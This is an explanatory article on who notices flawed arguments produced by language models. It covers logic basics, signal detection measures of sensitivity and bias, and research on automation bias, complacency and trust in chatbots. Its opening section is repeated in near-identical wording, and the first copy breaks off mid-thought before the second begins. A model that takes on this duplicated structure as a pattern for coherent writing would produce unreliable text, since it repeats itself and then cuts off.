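# Who notices when a machine-generated argument is unsound

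## What does noticing an unsound argument involve, and how is it measured?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce arguments for a diagnosis, a reading of a contract, or an answer to an exam question. Some of these arguments are unsound, and readers differ in how often they notice. Research on this difference comes from several fields. Psychologists have long studied how people reason and where they go wrong. Other researchers have studied how people work with automated systems in aviation and nuclear power. More recently, experimenters have given people deliberately flawed output from language models to see who objects.

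This kind of checking is part of human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that it fails easily. Overseers miss inaccurate outputs and sometimes add errors of their own.

### Valid, sound and strong arguments

An argument is a set of statements, the premises, together with a conclusion that they support or seem to support. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, meaning that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, so its conclusion must also be true.

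Suppose someone asks a chatbot what an old coin consists of and gets this reply:

> This coin sticks to a magnet. Only metals that contain iron stick to a magnet, so the coin contains iron. All steel contains iron. The coin is therefore steel.

The last step is invalid. All steel contains iron and so does the coin, but that doesn't make the coin steel. A reader can find this flaw from the text alone, without knowing anything about metals, because the step still fails when "coin", "iron" and "steel" are replaced with X, Y and Z.

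The reply also contains a false premise. Nickel and cobalt stick to magnets too, and in the 1960s Canada struck five-cent coins of nearly pure nickel. The step from the premise to "the coin contains iron" is valid, so even a reader who reasons flawlessly will miss the error unless she knows about nickel or looks it up.

The coin may still be steel, since many modern coins are steel under a thin plating. A reader therefore can't infer that the argument is sound because its conclusion is true, or that the conclusion is false because the argument is unsound. It can also be hard to tell bad logic from bad facts. If a charitable reader supplies the unstated premise "any coin that contains iron is steel", the last step becomes valid, and the fault is in the premise instead. Everyday arguments often leave premises unstated, so two careful readers can agree that an argument is flawed but disagree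 about whether the flaw is in its logic or its facts.

Many arguments aim to show that a conclusion is probable, not to prove it. If most magnetic coins in circulation have a steel core, for example, then a magnetic coin in somebody's change probably has one. A non-deductive argument like this is strong when its premises would make the conclusion probable if they were true, and weak otherwise. Further information can undermine a strong argument, but not a valid one, while every premise stays true. Learning that the coin is a Canadian five-cent piece from 1965 would remove the reason to think it has a steel core.

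A flaw is whatever makes an argument unsound or weak: a false premise, an invalid step, a decisive omission or an invented source. These flaws make different demands on a reader. An omission is probably the hardest to notice, because nothing on the page points to it. An invented source may look ordinary until someone tries to find it.

Flores Cruz (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, a doctoral dissertation in psychology that compared internal inconsistencies with external ones. In this line of research, an internal inconsistency usually means that a passage contradicts itself, and an external one that it contradicts what readers know about the world. Difficulty varies even among errors of pure reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logical accuracy of comments, and their ratings of fallacious comments varied by type of fallacy.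 How well someone does in a study therefore depends partly on which flaws the researchers chose to plant.

### From looking to acting

Noticing an unsound argument is easier to study as four steps. A person first has to examine the reasoning instead of just accepting the answer. Second, she has to sense that something is wrong. Third, she has to locate the flaw in a particular premise or step. Fourth, she has to act on it, such as by rejecting the answer, correcting it, looking something up, or warning a colleague. Rejecting the machine's answer after seeing it is called an override.

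Most experiments measure prompted checking, in which people judge an argument because someone has asked them to. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people, most of them professionals with analytical duties, 15 answers by the language model GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had left the reasoning intact and planted an error in the final conclusion. For each answer they asked, "Is the LLM's response correct?" In daily life, checking is mostly unprompted, and people notice or miss a flaw while using the output to write a letter or plan a treatment. A yes-or-no question also can't distinguish participants who found the planted error from those who rejected the answer for another reason, although Friedman and colleagues did collect written explanations for later analysis.

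People can override an AI system's wrong outputs one at a time without concluding that the system itself has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and participants answered 58% of the cases correctly. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

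The same experiment also shows the opposite failure, in which some participants evidently had the right answer and gave it up. Half the participants gave their own classification before they saw the AI's advice. Those first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the earlier ones, but the final answers in that block were right only 52% of the time, worse than the same people had managed alone. This suggests that noticing an error and acting on it should be treated separately. The numbers shouldn't be applied to written reasoning, though, because the AI gave a verdict with no argument, and in the last block the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture.

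Acting also depends on external circumstances. Gaube and colleagues split oversight into monitoring and intervening. In their account, catching errors works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions help. A junior doctor may spot a mistaken diagnosis but lack the authority to change it, in which case the last condition isn't met.

### What might explain the differences

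Several traits could make one person better than another at this, and they need definitions because they tend to travel together.

Domain knowledge is what a person knows about the subject of the argument, with or without professional experience, so an amateur coin collector has it for arguments about coins. It should help people sense and locate false premises and omissions, but help much less with steps that are invalid whatever the topic. It might also help with acting, since people who know a subject may be more willing to contradict a machine's confidently worded argument.

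Expertise is skill that comes from long training and practice in a field and shows in better performance. Years in a job don't guarantee it. Experts have domain knowledge and perhaps also a sense of where errors usually occur, which would help them look in the right place and suspect a problem early.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. It seems the ability most likely to help readers locate invalid steps, because they have to hold several claims in mind and check whether one follows from another. It doesn't supply factual knowledge, such as that nickel is magnetic. In exploratory analyses, Flores Cruz found that error detection was predicted by working memory and reading comprehension, which are related to fluid intelligence but distinct from it.

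Thinking habits are how people use the ability they have. One is need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire. A related habit is resisting an answer that springs to mind, which the short trick problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test are meant to measure. Habits like these should matter most for whether readers examine an argument at all, and those who don't will miss the flaw however able they are.

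Experience with AI could make people check arguments more or less carefully. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may check every citation from then on, while someone whose chatbot has worked well for a year may stop checking altogether. Experience mainly affects looking, by changing how much people trust the system, and may also affect locating, if familiarity teaches people where such systems typically go wrong. Prior belief could also affect looking, if people examine an argument harder when they dislike its conclusion, and it could make them slower to act against a conclusion they like.

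These are guesses about mechanism, and they are hard to test. Senior doctors and students, for example, differ in knowledge, practice, age, confidence and probably experience with AI, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

### Telling good judgement from general suspicion

Counting the flawed arguments a person catches can also mislead, because someone who rejects nearly everything will catch many of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial for effective oversight, and they propose studying it with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for decisions from uncertain evidence. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they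 perceive. Langer and colleagues hold that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect either one.

Their account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and they point out that researchers must first choose a standard for what counts as unfair. Weak arguments require a similar choice, because although a step is either valid or not, there is no definite answer to how much support a non-deductive conclusion needs. Someone has to set that threshold before anyone can score a reader against it.

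The theory assumes that each argument raises some amount of suspicion in the reader. Flawed arguments raise more on average, but some sound arguments seem more suspicious than some flawed ones. The reader rejects any argument that raises her suspicion above her own threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for sound and flawed arguments, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures response bias as the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

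Two observable numbers are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of flawed arguments that a reader rejects and F the share of sound ones that she rejects, which are her false rejections. The function z turns a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the reader rejects flawed and sound arguments at the same rate, so she can't tell them apart. A negative c means she rejects arguments readily, and a positive c means she accepts them readily.

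For example, a reader A who rejects 80% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0. A reader B who rejects 60% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51, since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Sound arguments rejected (F) | 50% | 10% |
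| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of rejections that are right, if 5% of arguments are flawed | 8% | 24% |

B catches fewer flaws than A but is the better judge. If B rejected half of all sound arguments, as A does, and B's d′ stayed the same, B would catch about 94% of the flawed ones, compared with A's 80%.

The last row of the table depends on how common flaws are. If 50 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, A rejects 40 flawed and 475 sound ones, so about 8% of A's rejections are right. B rejects 30 flawed and 95 sound ones, so 24% of B's rejections are right. When flaws are rare, even a decent judge's rejections are mostly wrong. Plain accuracy is also misleading here, because B gets 88.5% of the 1,000 arguments right, while someone who accepts everything without reading it gets 95%.

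So which threshold should a reader adopt? *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* has a standard answer in its appendix.

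## What does noticing an unsound argument involve, and how is it measured?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce arguments, such as reasons for a diagnosis, a reading of a contract or an answer to an exam question. Some of these arguments are unsound, and readers differ in how often they notice. Research on this difference comes from several fields. Psychologists have long studied how people reason and where they go wrong. Other researchers have observed how people work with automated systems in aviation and nuclear power. More recently, experimenters have begun giving people deliberately flawed output from language models to see who objects.

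Much depends on this kind of checking. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report that people in many fields now see human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that it fails easily. Overseers miss inaccurate outputs and sometimes add errors of their own.

### Valid, sound and strong arguments

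An argument consists of statements, called premises, and a conclusion that they support or seem to support. It is valid if the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The conclusion of a sound argument must therefore be true.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what metal an old coin is and gets this reply:

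> This coin sticks to a magnet. Only metals that contain iron stick to a magnet, so the coin contains iron. All steel contains iron. The coin is therefore steel.

The last step is invalid. All steel contains iron and so does the coin, but that doesn't make the coin steel, just as a cat is not a dog although both are animals. A reader can find this flaw from the text alone. Someone who knows nothing about metals could replace "coin", "iron" and "steel" with X, Y and Z and still see that the step fails.

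The reply also contains a false premise. Nickel and cobalt stick to magnets too, and in the 1960s Canada struck five-cent coins of nearly pure nickel. The step from the premise to "the coin contains iron" is valid, so checking the logic won't reveal the error. The reader has to know the subject or look it up.

The coin may still be steel, since many modern coins are steel under a thin plating. Checking that the conclusion is true therefore doesn't show whether the argument is sound, and a flaw in the argument isn't yet a reason to reject the conclusion. It can also be hard to tell bad logic from bad facts. A charitable reader might supply the unstated premise "any coin that contains iron is steel", which makes the last step valid but is itself false. Everyday arguments often leave premises unstated, so two careful readers can agree that an argument is flawed and disagree about whether the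 fault is in its logic or its facts.

Many arguments are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, not to prove it. For example, if most magnetic coins in circulation have a steel core, then a magnetic coin in somebody's change probably has one. A non-deductive argument like this is strong if its premises, if true, would make the conclusion probable, and weak otherwise. New information can undermine a strong argument even if all its premises are still true, which can't happen to a valid argument. Here, learning that the coin is a Canadian five-cent piece from 1965 would remove the reason to think it has a steel core.

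A flaw is anything that makes an argument unsound or weak: a false premise, an invalid step, a decisive omission, or an invented source, such as a study that doesn't exist. An omission is probably the hardest for a reader to notice, because nothing on the page points to it. An invented source may look ordinary until someone tries to find it.

*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, draws a similar distinction between internal and external inconsistencies. In this line of research, an internal inconsistency usually means that a passage contradicts itself, and an external one means that it contradicts what readers know about the world. Difficulty varies even among errors of pure reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people's ratings of the logical accuracy of comments differed by type of fallacy. How well people do in a study therefore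 depends partly on which flaws the researchers planted, and a person who does well on one set may do badly on another.

### From looking to acting

Noticing an unsound argument is easier to study as four steps than as a single event. A person has to examine the reasoning instead of just taking the answer, sense that something is wrong, locate the flaw in a particular premise or step, and act on it. Acting can mean rejecting the answer, correcting it, looking something up, or warning a colleague. Rejecting the machine's answer after seeing it is called an override.

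Many experiments use prompted checking, in which researchers ask people to judge an argument. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people, most of them professionals with analytical duties, 15 answers by the language model GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact and planted an error in the final conclusion. For each answer they asked, "Is the LLM's response correct?" In daily life, checking is mostly unprompted, and people have to notice flaws while using the output to write a letter or plan a treatment. Yes-or-no responses also don't show whether a participant found the planted error or rejected the answer for another reason, although Friedman and colleagues did collect written explanations for later analysis.

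People can override an AI system's wrong outputs one at a time without concluding that the system has become unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block, every correct answer required overriding the system, and participants answered 58% of cases correctly. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

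In the same experiment, some participants evidently made the opposite mistake, giving up a right answer after they saw the AI's advice. Half the participants gave their own classification before seeing the advice. In the last block, these first answers were about as accurate as in earlier blocks, but the final answers were right only 52% of the time, which is worse than the same people had managed alone. The AI gave a verdict without an argument, and in the last block the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture, so the results may not carry over to written reasoning. They still suggest that noticing an error and acting on it should be treated separately.

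Acting also depends on external circumstances. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. They say that catching errors works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions help. A junior doctor who spots a mistaken diagnosis but has no authority to change it meets the first two conditions but not the third.

### What might explain the differences

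Several traits could make one person better than another at this, and they need definitions because they tend to travel together.

Domain knowledge is what a person, such as an amateur coin collector, knows about the subject of the argument, with or without professional experience. It should help people sense and locate false premises and omissions, but matter much less for steps that are invalid whatever the topic. It might also help them act, since people who know a subject may be more willing to contradict a machine's confidently worded argument.

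Expertise is skill built through long training and practice in a field, and it shows in better performance. Years in a job don't guarantee it. An expert has domain knowledge and perhaps also a sense of where errors usually occur, which would help them look in the right place and suspect a problem early.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. It is the natural candidate for locating invalid steps, because a reader has to hold several claims in mind and check whether one follows from another. It does not supply factual knowledge, such as that nickel is magnetic. Flores Cruz found in exploratory analyses that working memory and reading comprehension predicted error detection. Both are related to fluid intelligence but distinct from it.

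Thinking habits concern how people use the ability they have. One is need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire. Another is resisting a wrong answer that springs to mind, which they test with the short trick problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Such habits should matter most for whether a reader examines an argument at all, since even a clever reader will miss the flaw in an argument they never examine.

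Experience with AI could make people more or less likely to notice an unsound argument. Someone who has caught an invented court case in a chatbot's reply may check every citation from then on, while someone whose chatbot has worked well for a year may stop checking. Experience mainly affects looking, by changing how much people trust AI, and it may also affect locating, if people learn where such systems typically go wrong. Prior belief could affect looking too, if people examine an argument harder when they dislike its conclusion, and it could make them slower to act against a conclusion they like.

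These are guesses about mechanism, and they are hard to test. Senior doctors and students, for example, differ in knowledge, practice, age, confidence and probably their history with AI, so comparing the two groups doesn't show which difference matters.

### Telling good judgement from general suspicion

Counting the flawed arguments a person catches can also mislead, because someone can catch many of them by rejecting nearly everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial for effective oversight. They propose studying it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze decisions made from uncertain evidence. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.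 They also give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity and response bias.

Their account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and they point out that researchers studying unfairness must first choose a standard. Something similar is true of weak arguments. Whether a step is valid has a definite answer, but how much support a non-deductive conclusion needs does not, so researchers must set a threshold before they can score readers' judgments.

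In this theory, each argument leaves the reader with some amount of suspicion. Flawed arguments raise more suspicion on average, though some sound arguments raise more than some flawed ones. The reader rejects an argument when her suspicion exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for sound and flawed arguments, in standard deviations. The criterion c measures response bias as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

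Two observable numbers are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of flawed arguments that a reader rejects and F the share of sound ones that she rejects, which are her false rejections. The function z turns a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the reader rejects flawed and sound arguments equally often, so she can't tell them apart. The value of c is negative if she rejects arguments readily and positive if she accepts them readily.

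Hypothetical reader A rejects 80% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, A's d′ is 0.84 and c is −0.42. Hypothetical reader B rejects 60% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, B's d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Sound arguments rejected (F) | 50% | 10% |
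| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of rejections that are right, if 5% of arguments are flawed | 8% | 24% |

B catches fewer flaws than A but is better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones. If B rejected half of all sound arguments, as A does, it would catch about 94% of the flawed ones at the same d′, compared with A's 80%.

The last row of the table depends on how common flaws are. If 50 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, A rejects 40 flawed and 475 sound ones, so about 8% of A's rejections are right. B rejects 30 flawed and 95 sound ones, so 24% of B's rejections are right. When flaws are rare, most rejections are wrong even from a decent judge. Plain accuracy is also very misleading here, because B gets 88.5% of the 1,000 arguments right, while someone who accepts everything without reading it gets 95%.

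So where should a reader set the threshold? The appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) contains the standard answer: it depends on how common the signal is, on d′, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. If p is the share of flawed arguments, the best criterion is

c* = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a false acceptance)]

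If 5% of arguments are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, B's best criterion is ln(19)/1.53, or about 1.92. B would then reject only one flawed argument in eight and almost no sound ones. If 5% are still flawed but accepting a flawed argument is 19 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best criterion is 0, and B would reject 78% of flawed arguments and 22% of sound ones. A response bias is therefore not a fault in itself, because it can be sensible to accept most of what a reliable system produces.

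A person who disagrees with a machine may be the one who is wrong, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they have noticed an error. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes an imaginary medical tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the diagnosis is yes or no and their mistakes are independent, a doctor and the tool will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. A doctor who always overrides the tool when they disagree will replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 18 of those 26 cases.

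Friedman and colleagues estimated that people rejected 54% of flawed answers of medium length and 19% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.99 under the same formulas. For short answers, the shares were 25% and 29%, giving a d′ of about −0.12, which indicates no discrimination. These are group averages from only seven flawed answers spread over three lengths, and the uncertainty is wide (13% to 42% for the short flawed ones). The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for flawed and sound arguments, and they give no finite d′ when a reader rejects all or none of either kind, which happens easily in short tests.

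A larger experiment shows more clearly why it is useful to measure d′ and the criterion separately. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. In some conditions, participants saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations had no significant effect on accuracy or d′, but they lowered the criterion, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different from anyone else's. The task was a word puzzle, and a "hit" meant finding a real theme, not rejecting bad advice, so the results provide little direct evidence about unsound arguments. They do show that a trait can go with better discrimination without a difference in how readily people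 say yes.

Flores Cruz found that readers who saw AI-generated text at 100 words per minute caught more inconsistencies than readers who saw it at 600, but only because they were more willing to report a problem. Their sensitivity was no better, so counting only the catches would have led to the mistaken conclusion that slow presentation improves judgement.

A study that shows people only flawed output can measure how often they catch flaws, but not how often they reject sound arguments (F), which is needed to calculate d′. On flawed output alone, A beats B by 80% to 60%, and a person who rejects everything beats them both. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10, when the fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as coming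 from "AI" or a "human colleague", so they could measure the label's effect. When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks ended up 22% further from the fair one under the AI label. But no teacher saw a correct mark, so the study could not show how well teachers tell wrong marks from right ones. A teacher who raises every mark would have seemed good at detecting harsh errors. Similarly, if experts reject more than beginners in a study that uses only flawed output, they may be better at spotting flaws or may just be more inclined to reject whatever they see.

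## How does trust decide whether people check at all?

People check only some of what a machine tells them, because checking takes time and they usually used the machine to save time. Researchers on automation were studying how people decide when to check long before chatbots existed, mostly with pilots and plant operators. Their main explanation is that people check the systems they distrust and don't check the ones they trust. This holds fairly well for chatbots, except that people who distrust a chatbot often don't check it either.

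### Misuse, disuse and well-placed trust

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it so much that they fail to monitor it or let it distort their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it when it would have helped.

Disuse often starts with false alarms. If a smoke detector goes off whenever somebody makes toast, its owner will eventually take out the battery. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set alarms without considering how rare the real danger is. Similarly, a reader who readily rejects arguments when few of them are flawed will reject many sound ones.

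In a well-known case of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in 1995, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the receiver had kept displaying estimated positions. The officers had other ways to work out their position. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident partly to their overreliance on the automated system.

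Parasuraman and Riley doubted that anyone could easily predict who would rely on a machine. Trust, mental workload and risk all affect the choice, but these factors interact, and people differ a great deal.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust matters most when a system is too complicated to understand fully, as a chatbot usually is for someone reading its answer. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits the system.

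Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot 100 questions and it answers 90 correctly. Her trust is well calibrated if she expects it to be right about 90% of the time, and too high if she expects 99%.

Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose 80 of the accountant's questions were about salaries and 20 about foreign pensions, and the chatbot got 78 of the salary questions right but only 12 of the pension questions. If she expects 91% accuracy on salaries and 88% on pensions, her trust has poor resolution, because it hardly changes while the chatbot's accuracy drops from 97.5% to 60%.

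Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's summaries but not its citations shows trust specific to a function. Trust can also be specific in time, as when a user trusts the chatbot less while it is disconnected from the web and trusts it again once the connection returns.

Fully calibrated trust matches a system's reliability from case to case as well as on average, which helps people choose which answers to check. Suppose the accountant has time to check 20 of the 100 answers. If she knows only that a tenth are wrong, she might pick 20 at random and can expect them to include two of the ten errors. If she also knows that the chatbot is weak on pensions, she can check the 20 pension answers, which contain eight of the errors.

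### Complacency as a shift of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and described it mainly as a matter of where attention goes. It appears when people have several things to do at once and their own tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A person with a reliable system shifts some of her attention from it to her other tasks. She then looks at the underlying evidence less often, and when the system fails she is probably looking elsewhere. Until then, each uneventful hour seems to confirm that she was right to look away, and Parasuraman and Manzey compare the result to learned carelessness.

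Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them, or to act wrongly because they followed its advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) associates wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey think the two overlap, because inattention plays a part in both. People can look at information without fully attending to it. In some of the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people called up information that contradicted the machine's advice and followed the advice anyway.

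The best-known evidence on professionals comes from flight simulators. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had about 25 professional pilots fly a simulated airliner with a computerized cockpit. Some of the automation failed without an alert, for instance by not carrying out a change of altitude, although the instruments showed what had happened. The pilots missed roughly half of these failures. The researchers also triggered a false engine-fire warning while the other engine readings stayed normal, and pilots shut the engine down.

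Obeying a fire warning isn't obviously foolish, since ignoring a real one could be dangerous. It is harder to excuse that many of the pilots later recalled seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. If readers of chatbot answers misremember in a similar way, they will overstate how much they checked when asked afterwards.

Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. That comparison came from an analysis after the fact, so it may be that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, and that neither training about it nor on-screen prompts to verify automated information had an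 effect.

From evidence like this, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. This doesn't mean experts are as vulnerable as beginners, but it does show that knowing what to look for isn't enough to catch a machine's mistakes. The pilots could read their instruments, and a physician who misses a mistake may well have known enough to catch it.

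### Why people miss rare errors more often

The more reliable a system is, the less practice people get at catching its mistakes, and the less reason they have to try. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), people searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see.

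Part of the explanation is the threshold for rejecting something. The best threshold rises as flaws become rarer, which is why the hypothetical reader B did best by letting seven in eight flawed arguments pass when only 5% of arguments were flawed. A reader who raises the threshold this way misses more flaws but is no worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through takes three hours to repair. Checking every answer then saves time only if more than about one answer in 18 is wrong. Someone whose system is more accurate than that can reasonably leave some answers unchecked, but she will still miss nearly all the errors that occur.

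People also learn how reliable a system is from the errors they discover, and they may not discover any for a long time. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, about 36% of its users will get correct answers to their first 50 questions. Consistent reliability can also make people less watchful. In an experiment on automation-induced complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two manual flight tasks while an automated system watched for engine faults. People caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when it kept switching between high and low.

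Errors that people miss make a chatbot's record look better than it is. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated their trust in chatbot answers before and after learning whether each was correct. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when an answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it turned out to be right. If those numbers added up, one exposed error would cancel about three confirmed successes. But an error has this effect only if people find out about it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who flagged a planted error in a model's reasoning reported much lower trust than people who missed it. Those who missed it had no signal to lower their trust, and they trusted the model almost as much as when the reasoning contained no error.

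A better system can still do less harm even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. If a system's error rate fell from 10% to 1% and its users went from catching 80% of errors to catching 40%, the share of answers with an uncaught error would still fall, from 2% to 0.6%. But human checking would become a weaker safeguard against the errors that remain. For the same reason, experiments probably make people look more vigilant than they are at work, since half the outputs in them are often flawed.

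### Some people always check and others never do

If trust had good resolution, people would check a chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested something close to this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. A button on every page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

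Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI for all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did for only some. People who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. Their trust wasn't completely indiscriminate, since people were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether they checked it.

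The real share of people who never check is probably higher than 63 in 199. Participants knew the extension was recording them, and the researchers had removed those who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished very quickly. Participants also rated their trust after the task. Someone who has just caught a chatbot in two mistakes has a reason to report less trust, so some of the correlation may exist because checking lowered trust.

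Trust worked much like response bias in this experiment. More trusting people gave more correct answers when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so trust made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. Visiting more ordinary web pages wasn't associated with higher accuracy either. The researchers had picked questions on which search results mislead, so we can't infer much from this result about easier questions, but it does show that someone can check conscientiously and still get the wrong answer.

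Distrust doesn't reliably lead to checking, either. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts had ChatGPT make some for them. One said the chatbot could always make mistakes, small or large, and another didn't trust it with complicated graphs, but participants still rarely verified its output. Their attempts to fix visible problems often failed, and one adjustment ruined a whole chart. Suspicion is of little use to people who don't know how to check the output or what to do about the errors they find.

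Telling readers that a machine wrote something may not make them more watchful. Flores Cruz told some readers that a passage came from an AI system, told others that a person had written it, and told a third group nothing about the author. The label had no significant effect on how many inconsistencies readers caught, on their sensitivity or on their response bias. In a study of Greek teachers by Goulas and colleagues, however, an "AI" label moved the teachers' marks for harshly graded work further from the fair mark. The tasks could explain the difference, because a teacher who is unsure what mark an exercise deserves can defer to whoever marked it first, whereas a reader can spot a contradiction between two sentences without knowing who wrote them. The label may also have had a small effect that Flores Cruz's study didn't detect.

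Flores Cruz also found that the slower presentation that made readers more willing to report inconsistencies did not change their attitudes towards AI. People can evidently become more willing to object without becoming more distrustful.

### Fifteen per cent or ninety-two?

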